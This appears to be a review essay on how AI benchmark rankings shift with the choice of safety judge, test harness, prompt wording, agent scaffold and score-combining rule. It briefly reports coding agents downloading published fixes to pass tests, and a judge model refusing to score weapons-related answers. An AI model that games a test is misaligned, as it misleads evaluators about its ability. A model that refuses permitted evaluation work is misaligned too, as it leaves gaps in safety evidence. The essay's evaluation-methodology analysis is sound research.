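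The main limit of this audit is the choice of answers. To save money, people labelled only answers that one judge, a version of StrongReject, had already marked as harmful. That judge had therefore mislabelled every safe answer in the set, and other judges are likely to get the same ones wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers are plain refusals that any judge labels correctly, a judge that gets only 55 of the other 100 right is 55% accurate on the difficult answers but 95.5% accurate overall. The audit also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed, because nobody checked the ones it had marked as safe.

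The low figure still matters for rankings, because plain refusals do little to separate models with close scores. Accuracy also differed by model. On direct requests with no attack, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from the larger Gemma model. Taking a vote among judges wouldn't reliably help, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed with one another but not with the human labellers. Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, whereas judges such as StrongReject check for useful content.

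False alarms also build up when an evaluator counts an attack as successful if the judge flags even one answer. If a judge flags 1% of safe answers at random, a model that gives 100 safe answers to a request has a 63% chance of being marked as broken. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported success rate used very many attempts, and its success rate became the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

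Mu's results are much more favourable. On 400 human-labelled answers that included refusals, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongReject 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On a second set of 330 answers with no refusals, JADES agreed with people 95.2% of the time, so easy refusals can't fully explain why Mu's judges did so much better than those in the audit. Mu also didn't select answers based on whether a judge had flagged them, which probably explains part of the difference.

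High accuracy on such sets can make a judge look better than it is, though. Only 73 of the 330 answers were harmful, so calling all of them safe would be right 78% of the time. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, scored 85.5%, but about a third of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Even JADES flagged 5.8% of the safe answers in the first set. If it flagged the same share of safe answers from A, whose true rate of harmful answers is 5.0%, false alarms would outnumber harmful answers. In practice, the false alarm rate would depend on how many of A's safe answers were plain refusals. Mu compares the judges' errors across kinds of attack but not across models, so the results don't show whether the remaining errors would change a ranking.

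Agreement varies just as widely in other comparisons. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, one judge model and a person who couldn't see its labels reached a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) on whether 185 answers gave harmful help. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges on the same answers and found a kappa of only about 0.23 among them. Two of the judges, both language models with written instructions, reached 0.67 with each other, while StrongReject, which scores answers against a rubric, hardly agreed with some of the others at all. Judges that use different definitions of harm will disagree even if each applies its own definition perfectly.

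### Ambiguous answers and wide gaps

Judges have most trouble with answers that neither help nor refuse. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small language models designed for devices with little computing power. These models sometimes reply with nonsense. A safe answer scores 1, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a harmful one 0. For 16 of the models, both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B labelled the answers to HarmBench. The two judges gave the same label 75% of the time. In most of the other cases, only one of them called the answer ambiguous. One judge called an answer safe and the other called it harmful only 4% of the time.

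But GPT-4o had labelled 55% of the answers ambiguous. Shaik and colleagues recomputed the ranking with those answers counted as harmful, as safe, as something in between, or not at all. Across these options, a model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 positions under GPT-4o's labels and 4.5 under Llama's. On a simpler test of 100 short and obviously unsafe requests, GPT-4o called only 6% of answers ambiguous, and ranks varied by about one position. The two judges contradicted each other more often on that test, in 11% of cases, so the instability on HarmBench came from how ambiguous answers were counted, not from outright contradictions. Larger models receive far fewer ambiguous labels, so the problem is probably much smaller for the leading chatbots.

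The best evidence that a ranking can survive a change of judge comes from a Bengali safety benchmark. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, gave 18 models 879 harmful requests in Bengali and English. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled all 15,822 answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled them again. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.981. (This is another measure of agreement between rankings, based on how far each model moves, and 1 again means an identical order.)

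The wide spread between the models helps explain this. Their rates ran from 3.9% to 89.5%, with an average gap of five points between neighbours in the ranking. Even with a correlation of 0.981, the order could have changed in many places. If each of the 18 models swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation would still be 0.981, but nine of the 153 pairs would be reversed and tau would be 0.88. The Bengali result is therefore compatible with Zhang's 0.89. In both, the broad order held, though some neighbours may have changed places.

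Islam and colleagues also found that changing the definition of harm can reverse a gap that is too wide for a change of judge to reverse. Their judge had separate labels for partly and fully harmful answers. When both counted as harmful, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked much safer, with a rate of 17.1% against 41.4% for GPT-5-mini. When only fully harmful answers counted, GPT-5-mini had the lower rate, 3.4% against 5.5%. People also find it difficult to separate partly from fully harmful answers. Two native speakers who labelled 300 of the answers reached a kappa of 0.59 on whether an answer was at least partly harmful, but only 0.29 when they also had to say how harmful it was.

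## Whether the test setup decides which model comes first

A multiple-choice test needs no judge because it has an answer key. The ranking can still depend on the harness, which includes the order of the options, the prompt format (such as whether letters or digits label the options), and the method for determining which option the model chose.

One way is to let the model write an answer and have software search the text for a letter or digit. The other is to compare likelihoods. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the software can attach each option to the question in turn and compute

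score of an option = sum of the log probabilities of its tokens / number of tokens

Dividing by the number of tokens, the word pieces that the model works with, keeps long options from losing just because of their length. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The two methods can disagree. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that sees a list of cities may write the letter for Canberra but give "Sydney" a higher likelihood because Sydney is a more common word.

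*When Benchmarks Are Targets* (Alzahrani et al., 2024) reported that changing details of the test setup could move models by several places on a public leaderboard. Parupudi went further and recorded whether each model answered each question correctly under every setup.

### Twelve models under 26 setups

The 12 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They answered 3,679 questions from four benchmarks. There were 24 setups in which the software read a written answer, one for each combination of four prompt formats and six option orders. Two more setups used likelihoods. In the reference setup, which had lettered options in their original order, Gemma 31B came first with 88%. Across all 26 setups, its score ranged from 31% to 89%.

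| Format | Setups | Winner | Winner's score | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | Gemma 31B | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in brackets | 6 | Gemma 31B | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| Digits | 6 | Qwen 14B | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Letters, with an instruction to pick the best choice | 6 | Gemma 31B four times, Qwen 14B twice | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Likelihood | 2 | Llama 70B once, Mixtral once | 61% | 1 and 3 |

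Four models came first at least once, but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places, 18 by wide margins. If two models differ on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the lead is about 27 questions. A lead of 91 is then more than three standard errors, and the leads of 7 to 27 could easily be due to chance. The order of the options changed the winner only in the format with these close results.

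The rest of the ranking changed too. Kendall's tau between the reference order and the other orders averaged 0.42, so the other setups reversed, on average, about 19 of the 66 pairs of models.

### What the stable questions can show

Parupudi treats a question as stable for a model if the result is the same under all 26 setups. For each pair of neighbours in the reference ranking, only 72 to 336 questions (2% to 9% of the test) were stable for both models. On those questions, the two models had identical results in five of the 11 pairs and differed on a single question in four. In the other two pairs, the differences cancelled out. On average, questions whose results changed with the setup accounted for 95.7% of the gap between neighbours.

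This percentage depends heavily on the definition of "stable". Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting a question right under each setup, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the question right under every setup is 74% with six setups but only 26% with 26 setups. Adding setups therefore shrinks the stable set even if no setup gives any model an advantage.

The percentage can be high even when one model is obviously better. For example, a program that always answers "A" would be right under some setups and wrong under others on every question, because each option comes first in at least one of Parupudi's six orders. A perfect model would beat it by roughly 60 points in the reference setup, but the whole gap would come from questions whose results change with the setup.

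The results were similar for two of the real models. Mixtral led the smallest Llama model by 8.2 points, or about 300 questions, and all of that gap came from questions whose results changed between setups. Even so, Mixtral stayed ahead under all 26 setups.

The number of setups that reverse a pair is better evidence. For neighbouring models, it ranged from 0 to 21. The three pairs that reversed under most setups were only 0.1 to 1.3 points apart in the reference ranking, which fits the tiers view. But Gemma 31B's 4.8-point lead over Llama 70B, which is too large to be chance, also reversed under eight setups: all six with digits and both with likelihoods.

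Shortening a benchmark makes the winner less certain. With 100 randomly chosen questions, an average of 5.1 different models came first under at least one setup, compared with four on the full test. Choosing the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones raised the average to 5.7, because results on those questions also changed more with the setup.

### Likelihoods, digits and unreadable answers

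The two likelihood setups are the easiest to challenge. The model never saw the options side by side, so a question that asked "which of the following" made little sense. The lowest score in the study, 28%, came from a likelihood setup and is barely better than guessing. The same model scored 80% in the reference setup. Without these two setups, Llama 70B and Mixtral never rank first, and only two winners remain. (Mixtral's win also disappears if one of the four benchmarks is left out.) Still, likelihood scoring is the default in widely used evaluation software, so a published ranking may well depend on it.

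The switch from letters to digits is harder to dismiss, because it moved first place from Gemma to Qwen under all six option orders and did not involve likelihoods. But Qwen's winning scores were only 60% to 63%, down from 80% in the reference setup, and a change of labels is unlikely to have reduced its knowledge. The software allowed only eight tokens per answer and marked an answer wrong if it found no label, so a model that began with a full sentence could lose the point. When looking for letters, it also capitalised the text first, so the word "a" could count as option A. Since Parupudi did not separate unreadable answers from wrong ones, the digit results may depend more on whether a model replies with a bare number than on whether it can answer the question.

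Parupudi tested no frontier models, the most capable systems, and doesn't claim that effects of this size carry over to them. Evaluators usually score frontier models on written answers, so the likelihood results have little bearing on them. Frontier models probably also follow simple instructions about labels more reliably than the models Parupudi tested. A small change of format could still change the order of two models with similar scores, but the experiment is weak evidence that it would make a frontier model drop from first place to ninth, as Gemma did under one likelihood setup.

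### Rewording the questions

Rewording a question changes the test item, not just the harness, but it raises the same problem because an evaluator could have chosen either wording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks before and after two kinds of rewording. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

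| Benchmark | Questions | Tau after synonyms | Tau after new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 15,858 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (clinical cases) | 135 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average MMLU score by 7.7 points but reversed the order of only two or three of the 253 pairs of models, because most models' scores fell by a similar amount. The synonyms may have caused some of the drop by making questions harder. For example, Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities", which is not the name of his theory.

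A tau of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs of models switched order. Kostić and colleagues conclude that rankings are less stable on complex tasks, but SQuAD and AMEGA also had far fewer questions, which may explain the difference in tau as much as complexity does.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found larger changes among six open-weight models. A single alteration, such as a typo or extra punctuation, changed their order on a benchmark in 63% of cases. That figure counts even one swap between neighbouring models, so the rank correlations are more informative. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt gave Spearman correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original order, about the same as moving one of the six models three places. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91. Rankings were generally steadier when the prompt included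 a few solved examples.

Adding extra characters around the prompt changed the models' ranking because it lowered some models' scores much more than others. In the worst case, the smallest Llama model lost 21.6 points on average and the largest Qwen model lost 5.4. However, Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of the reordering may be ordinary variation between runs.

The study left GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 out of its ranking analysis but did measure how paraphrasing affected their scores. The worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 5.7 points and Claude's by 0.4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its figure may not reflect its usual performance, but the results suggest that a gap of a few points between frontier models could depend on wording.

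### Agents and their tools

The harness does much more for AI agents, where it is also called a scaffold. It supplies the tools, passes their output back to the model, shortens the history when it grows too long, and controls when the agent stops. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that among comparable frontier models on long tasks, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than with the standard one.

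This comparison depends on which models are included, since six closely matched models will always have a small spread. A large harness effect can also leave the order unchanged. In another of the paper's examples, switching harness lowered both models' scores by 34 points, from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 46% to 12% for GPT-5, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead.

Many such comparisons also rest on single runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models under three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs without changes. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many.

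In these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 came first under all three harnesses, but the order below it changed. It solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks across the three harnesses, while none of the other six models tested under all three solved more than 27. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came second under OpenCode, with 27 tasks in both runs, but fourth under mini-SWE-agent, with 21 and 20. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, the four models tested kept the same order under all three harnesses.

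Output limits can cause real differences in scores. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower under OpenCode on the larger set, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers that reached the maximum length. Agents that run out of time or steps also usually fail, so strict limits lower the scores of models that work slowly or write at length. But using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% under one harness and 57.8% under another, and the lower-scoring run used about 65 times as many input tokens.

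Internet access can change what the test measures. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the web.

Other comparisons also find that the best harness depends on the model. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex consistently helped the four models tested under both. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither specialised harness seemed to outperform METR's simpler ones for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

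Leaderboards can therefore rank combinations of model and harness more reliably than they rank the models alone. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated both on nine agent benchmarks. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the models' reliability by at most 0.10, because more tasks can't average out an advantage that comes from the harness. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so these estimates are rough. The problem mainly affects buyers who plan to put the winning model into another product rather than use the same combination as the leaderboard.

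### The same problem in safety tests

Changing the format can also reverse a safety ranking. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models the same 70 questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the models chose from listed options, GPT-5.2 avoided sycophancy 57% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 42%. When they wrote their own answers, Opus came first with 75% and GPT-5.2 scored 60%.

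With so few questions, each 15-point lead is only about two standard errors. Software extracted the chosen options, but a language model judged the written answers, so we can't tell from the reversal whether the format changed the models' behaviour or only how it was measured.

In a larger experiment on four safety benchmarks, Gringras compared direct questions with three agent harnesses. Among the five models with results on all four benchmarks, Opus led GPT-5.2 by about 12 points on direct questions, and Llama 4 came last. Opus stayed first under every harness, but under one called map-reduce, Llama 4 rose to second place, about two points behind.

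Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model, and combines the results. Most of the copies never saw the answer options. On a subset of questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the lost points for four of the five models, but none for Llama 4. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from using a harness that didn't suit a multiple-choice test.

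The harness can also change how models rank at following the rules of a particular job. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules in 156 cases. One Qwen model ranked first, with 93.6%, when the harness included a reviewer, and last, with 82.1%, when the model had to search for the rules. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, so the exact places are uncertain, but Qwen's drop between the two harnesses was statistically significant. A bank whose system makes the model search for its rules would learn little from Qwen's first place in the harness with a reviewer.

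## Whether the rule for combining scores decides the winner

A benchmark with several categories needs a rule for combining the category scores, even when every model is tested with the same items, judge and harness. Suppose three models each receive harmful requests in four categories, and each category score is the percentage of requests the model handles safely.

| Model | Weapons | Fraud | Harassment | Hacking | Mean | Worst category | Average place |
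|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99 | 99 | 99 | 60 | 89.25 | 60 | 2.00 |
| Y | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88.00 | 88 | 2.25 |
| Z | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 85.00 | 70 | 1.75 |

Model X has the best mean score, Y has the best score in its worst category, and Z has the best average rank across categories, so each developer could truthfully advertise its model as the safest of the three.

The ranking by average place also depends on which models are included. Y and Z tie when X is left out, each leading in two categories with an average place of 1.5. Including X puts Z half a place ahead of Y, even though neither Y's nor Z's answers change. X finished between them on weapons and fraud, which pushed Y down a place in both categories and left Z where it was.

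### Which rule suits which question

The mean suits a buyer who expects all four kinds of request equally often and considers harmful answers equally serious in each. X is the best choice for that buyer because it gives harmful answers to 10.75% of the requests, compared with 12% for Y. If some categories are more common or more serious, the buyer needs a weighted mean. A small change in the weights is enough to change the winner, since Y overtakes X once the weight on hacking rises from 25% to more than about 28%.

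Worst-category scoring makes sense when an adversary will take any kind of harmful help and can look for the weak spot. Such a person would soon find that X gives harmful answers to 40% of hacking requests. But someone who wants only weapons advice can't use that weakness, and against that person Y is the worst of the three. The weapons score alone is a better measure of that risk than any combined score.

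Chance also lowers a worst-category score. If a model truly handles 90% of requests safely in every category, and each of the four categories has 25 requests, its lowest category score will average about 84%. More categories, or fewer requests in each, would lower it further, so worst-category scores aren't comparable between benchmarks that differ in either way.

Average place is useful when categories have different scales, such as a percentage and a rating from 1 to 5, because it uses only the order of the models within each category. But it ignores the size of the gaps between models, so Z's one-point leads over X on weapons and fraud together cancel out X's 29-point lead on harassment.

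Some safety scores combine two opposite errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that merging them into one number requires assumptions about how bad each error is and what share of requests is harmful. Suppose model G answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones, while model H answers 6% and refuses 3%. If half of all requests are harmful, G is better as long as a harmful answer is more than 1.75 times as bad as a needless refusal. If only one request in 100 is harmful, G is better only if a harmful answer is more than about 173 times as bad.

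The rule makes a large difference on some leaderboards. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) compares ranking models by their mean score with ranking them by their lowest score on two leaderboards from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. On the leaderboard with 22 models and five tests, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 and shared four of their top five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth by mean score to 12th by lowest score because it scored 0.28 on a mathematics test. On the other leaderboard, with 54 models and ten tests, the two rankings shared none of their top five models.

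Differences in scale probably explain much of that second result. The lowest score usually came from a translation test that uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation and can be low even for good translations. Ranking by lowest score was therefore close to ranking by translation alone. The rule makes more sense for harm categories that are all scored with the same kind of percentage.

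### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting theorists have long studied the same problem in elections. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each task in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. In those terms, X was a spoiler in the contest between Y and Z.

An evaluator could try to avoid spoilers by comparing the models two at a time and ranking each pair by which model does better on more tasks. But these comparisons can form a cycle. In a nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, three models finish in the order 1-2-3 on four tasks, 2-3-1 on three and 3-1-2 on two. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so whichever model the evaluator puts first, another one beats it on most tasks.

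The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer voting rule solves this problem. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, with at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only each task's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- If every task puts one model ahead of another, the final ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
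- The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task results.

Benchmarks that combine rankings usually give up the third condition. Many use win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks and opponents, which gives the same order as average place when there are no ties. HELM used it until 2025, then switched to mean scores because win rates depend on which models take part, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

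The switch from win rate to mean score made cheating easier. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would need to include in a model's training for it to rank first, assuming that training on a task makes the model the top scorer on it. On a HELM benchmark with 57 subjects, the median model would need training on 44.5 subjects under win rate and 16 under the mean. The mean requires fewer because a perfect score on one task can make up for small deficits on many others, while win rate counts every win the same regardless of its margin.

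Arrow's theorem does not apply to the mean, which uses the size of each score as well as the order. X leads Y by 1.25 points whether or not Z is included. However, the mean is a fair comparison only if a point means the same in every category, and even ordinary labelling errors can change that. Suppose random errors shrink all the gaps on weapons, fraud and harassment by a sixth. X's combined lead over Y in those three categories drops from 33 points to 27.5, less than Y's 28-point lead on hacking, so Y takes first place by mean even though the order within each category stays the same.

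Zhang and Hardt measured how far irrelevant changes like these could move models on seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that combine rankings. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking could change. A benchmark of near-identical tasks would be very stable but would measure only one thing. They measured instability by searching for the largest possible reshuffle, much as other researchers searched for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena, so their measure overstates the effect of an average change.

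### Choosing among imperfect rules

Some rules suffer less from spoilers than others. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules for benchmarks. Plurality counts first places. Borda gives points for every place, which is equivalent to ranking models by their average place. Copeland counts the rivals a model beats on most tasks and subtracts the number that beat it. To test for spoilers, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from GLUE, a language benchmark with 30 entries, and added the others one at a time. On average, these additions changed the order of the systems already ranked about eight times under Borda, three times under Copeland and never under the mean.

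The rules often produced the same winner. Rofin and colleagues compared five rules with the mean, and on GLUE all five ranked the same system first as the mean did. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor with 22 entries, three of the five ranked a different system first. Plurality left many systems tied because most of them never came first on any task. A rule built to pick a winner may therefore be a poor choice for ranking a full leaderboard.

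In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply to the pessimistic reading of the theorem by rejecting its last condition. They argue that benchmark results are not arbitrary, so a rule doesn't have to handle every conceivable combination. Their "voters" are metrics such as accuracy and speed, not tasks. Suppose the models can be lined up, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that performance on each metric is best at one point on the line and gets worse with distance from it in either direction. Results with this structure are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of metrics, majority comparisons between models can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The paper proves similar results for two other regular structures.

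If results are single-peaked, at least one of any three models never comes last among the three. X, Y and Z fail this check, because Y comes last on weapons and fraud, Z on harassment and X on hacking. Chatbots that differ mainly in how cautious they are might pass it, with harm metrics favouring the most cautious end of the line and needless-refusal metrics the least cautious.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM's version of MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the results were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. But when they compared models on accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found circles in 51 of the subjects. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Arrow's theorem therefore isn't a problem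 for every benchmark, but an evaluator has to check whether the results have a structure that avoids it, such as being single-peaked.

### Scaling scores to the other entrants

Before averaging metrics with different units, evaluators often put them on a common scale. A popular method is min-max scaling:

scaled score = 100 × (score − lowest score in the category) / (highest − lowest)

The best model in each category gets 100 and the worst gets 0, so every model's score depends on the others. Suppose we add a fourth model, W, that handles 40% of requests safely in every category. Adding W changes the winner, even though W comes last in every category.

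| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the original scores | 89.3 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| Mean after min-max scaling, without W | 70.8 | 40.5 | 58.9 |
| Mean after min-max scaling, with W | 84.6 | 85.3 | 78.3 |

Without W, Y gets 0 on weapons and fraud because it is 12 points behind the best model. Adding W widens the scale in those categories, so the same 12-point gap lowers Y's score much less, and Y rises from last place to first. With the original percentages, adding W would not have changed the order of the other models.

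Scaling scores between fixed endpoints avoids this problem, because a new entrant can't move the endpoints and so can't change any other agent's score. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tests AI agents on running a simulated online clothes shop. It scales each agent's profits between the results of two simple programs, one that never acts and one that is the best of several scripted shopkeepers.

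Scaling probably matters less when there are many entrants, because one newcomer is less likely to have the highest or lowest score. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) ranked 135 countries, not models, and recomputed the ranking with 47 combinations of scaling, weights and combining rules. Countries moved relatively little when only the scaling changed and the scores were still combined with ordinary averages. They moved most under geometric averages, which multiply scores and so penalise a country that is strong in one area and weak in another.

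The index publishes a rank interval for each country. Norway is first throughout its interval, while South Africa, ranked 77th, has an interval from 48th to 79th. These intervals cover only versions of the index that use ordinary averages and simple scaling, and they leave out the most extreme results, so they understate how much the choice of rule can matter.

### What happens to real rankings

StoreBench's overall score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability (such as shipping orders on time) and 10% to staying active throughout. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also ranked the models with 50% on business results and 40% on reliability, and on business results alone. The top four of the seven models and the last one kept their places under all three weightings. The other two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, swapped places when reliability counted for 40%.

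Changing the weights on the component scores couldn't have moved the top four models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Claude Opus 4.8 on both business and reliability, Opus beat Claude Fable 5 on both, and so on down to fourth place. All seven models got full marks for staying active. A model that scores at least as well as another on every component can't fall behind it under any set of weights. Gemini and GPT are the only pair in which each model leads on a component, and they swap places once reliability has more than about half the weight of business.

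DeepSeek, which has the best mean score across the 11 shop scenarios, also leads when the results are combined in other ways. It came first in only four scenarios but second in the other seven, which gives it the best average place, at 1.6 against 2.4 for Opus. Its lowest score in any scenario is also higher than any other model's lowest, though only by 0.595 to 0.583.

The winner is less secure in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far prompts shift a model's register. The same four models took the top four places under every combination of components the researchers tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first under the published formula, while Gemma-3-27B came first when one of the formula's components was used alone. The two models' confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so there was little evidence for ranking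 either above the other.

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark with images, used two AI judges and compared four rules for combining their verdicts. On one part of the benchmark, the average attack success rate was 33.1% with one judge alone and 24.0% with the other. Of the 12 models, the most vulnerable and the least vulnerable were still the same under all four rules.

### A dashboard that lets users choose the rule

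A public dashboard from September 2026 lets readers change the rule for combining scores. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) organises 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The researchers put each item to 18 models in several rewordings and in a longer invented work scenario. Users can see either a model's average over these versions or a worst-case score, which takes the model's lowest result on each item and averages across items.

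Scoring models by their worst case lowers their scores by 14 to 37 points but barely changes their order. Only five of the 153 pairs of models swap, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.93, and the top three stay in place. Llama 3.1 8B falls the most, from 72 to 36. It drops only two places, from 11th to 13th, but goes from level with Qwen 3.7 Flash to 13 points behind, a change that a buyer who looked only at ranks would miss.

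The dashboard's worst case uses the worst version of each item, not the worst of the four risks. In the overview of nine companies, each company's overall score is the mean of its four risk scores. If it were the lowest of the four instead, Z.ai would pass xAI, and Alibaba would pass Google. The other five companies would keep their places.

Taking the lowest result also gives a judge's false alarms more influence, as does counting an attack as successful after a single flagged answer. Some of the rewordings changed the question. A human reviewer found that 83% of a sample of rewordings tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

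A slider on the dashboard mixes in capability, on the reasoning that a more capable model could do more damage. With a safety score s, a capability score c and a slider setting w between 0 and 1,

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

As w rises from 0 to 1, the combined score shifts from counting only safety to counting only lack of capability. At w = 0, a model with a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 60 would rank above a less capable model with scores of 72 and 20, but it would fall behind once w passed about 0.22. Raising w changes what the score measures, from how well a model behaves to how much harm it might do, so a ranking that doesn't state w can't be read as either. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

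### Which results count

An evaluator also has to decide how to handle crashes, unreadable answers and tests that a model never took. In medical competitions, teams could gain by withholding bad cases, and an AI evaluator can produce the same effect by averaging only the remaining scores. Adeleke and colleagues explain that leaving a missing score out of an average is equivalent to replacing it with the average of the other scores. If X never took the hacking test, its mean would be 99, as though it had scored 99 on hacking instead of 60.

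Voting rules can combine results without inventing a score for a test that a model didn't take. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies them to 37 models on 39 HELM tests, ranking only the models that took each test. A model can still gain by skipping a subject it is weak in. Without the hacking test, for example, X would beat Y in all three remaining categories.

How a failure is counted should depend on its cause. Raghuvanshi and colleagues rerun an attempt if the connection or the test software fails, but keep the score if the agent gives up. In their year-long version of the shop test, Gemini 3.8 Flash sat idle in four of nine attempts, on the mistaken assumption that a background program was running the shop. Its mean was 0.496, the lowest of the seven models. Its other five attempts averaged 0.799, which would have put it just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged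 0.783. Dropping the idle attempts would have hidden a fault that matters a great deal to a shop owner.

Unreadable answers are harder to classify, because either the model or the software that reads its answers may be at fault. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which Qwen3.6 beat Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% when software extracted the choice from a written answer. When the software compared the probabilities of the options instead, Gemma-4 won by 86.6% to 59.2%. The paper also warns against combining or comparing scores from different sets of questions, a problem that arises whenever an evaluator drops different questions for different models.

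Judges can also leave gaps in the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two judges for the EU dashboard, refused to score 12 of the answers that Emmerson and colleagues sampled for a comparison with human raters. Ten of the 12 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the sample contained only 15 answers on that subject. Dropping the unscored answers would mainly remove evidence about the most dangerous subject.

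When an evaluator doesn't know why some answers are unusable, they can report the range of possible results. Suppose chatbot B gave 16 harmful answers to 400 requests, and ten more answers were unusable. Its harmful-response rate is between 4.0%, if all ten would have been safe, and 6.5%, if all ten would have been harmful. Chatbot A's rate of 5.0% falls inside that range, so the evaluator can't tell from this test which chatbot did better.

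### Private tests and published scores

Readers can't correct for missing results if they don't know the tests took place. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and made only one public. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google from January to March 2025. The paper's conference abstract adds that the company with 27 versions released one model, which took second place.

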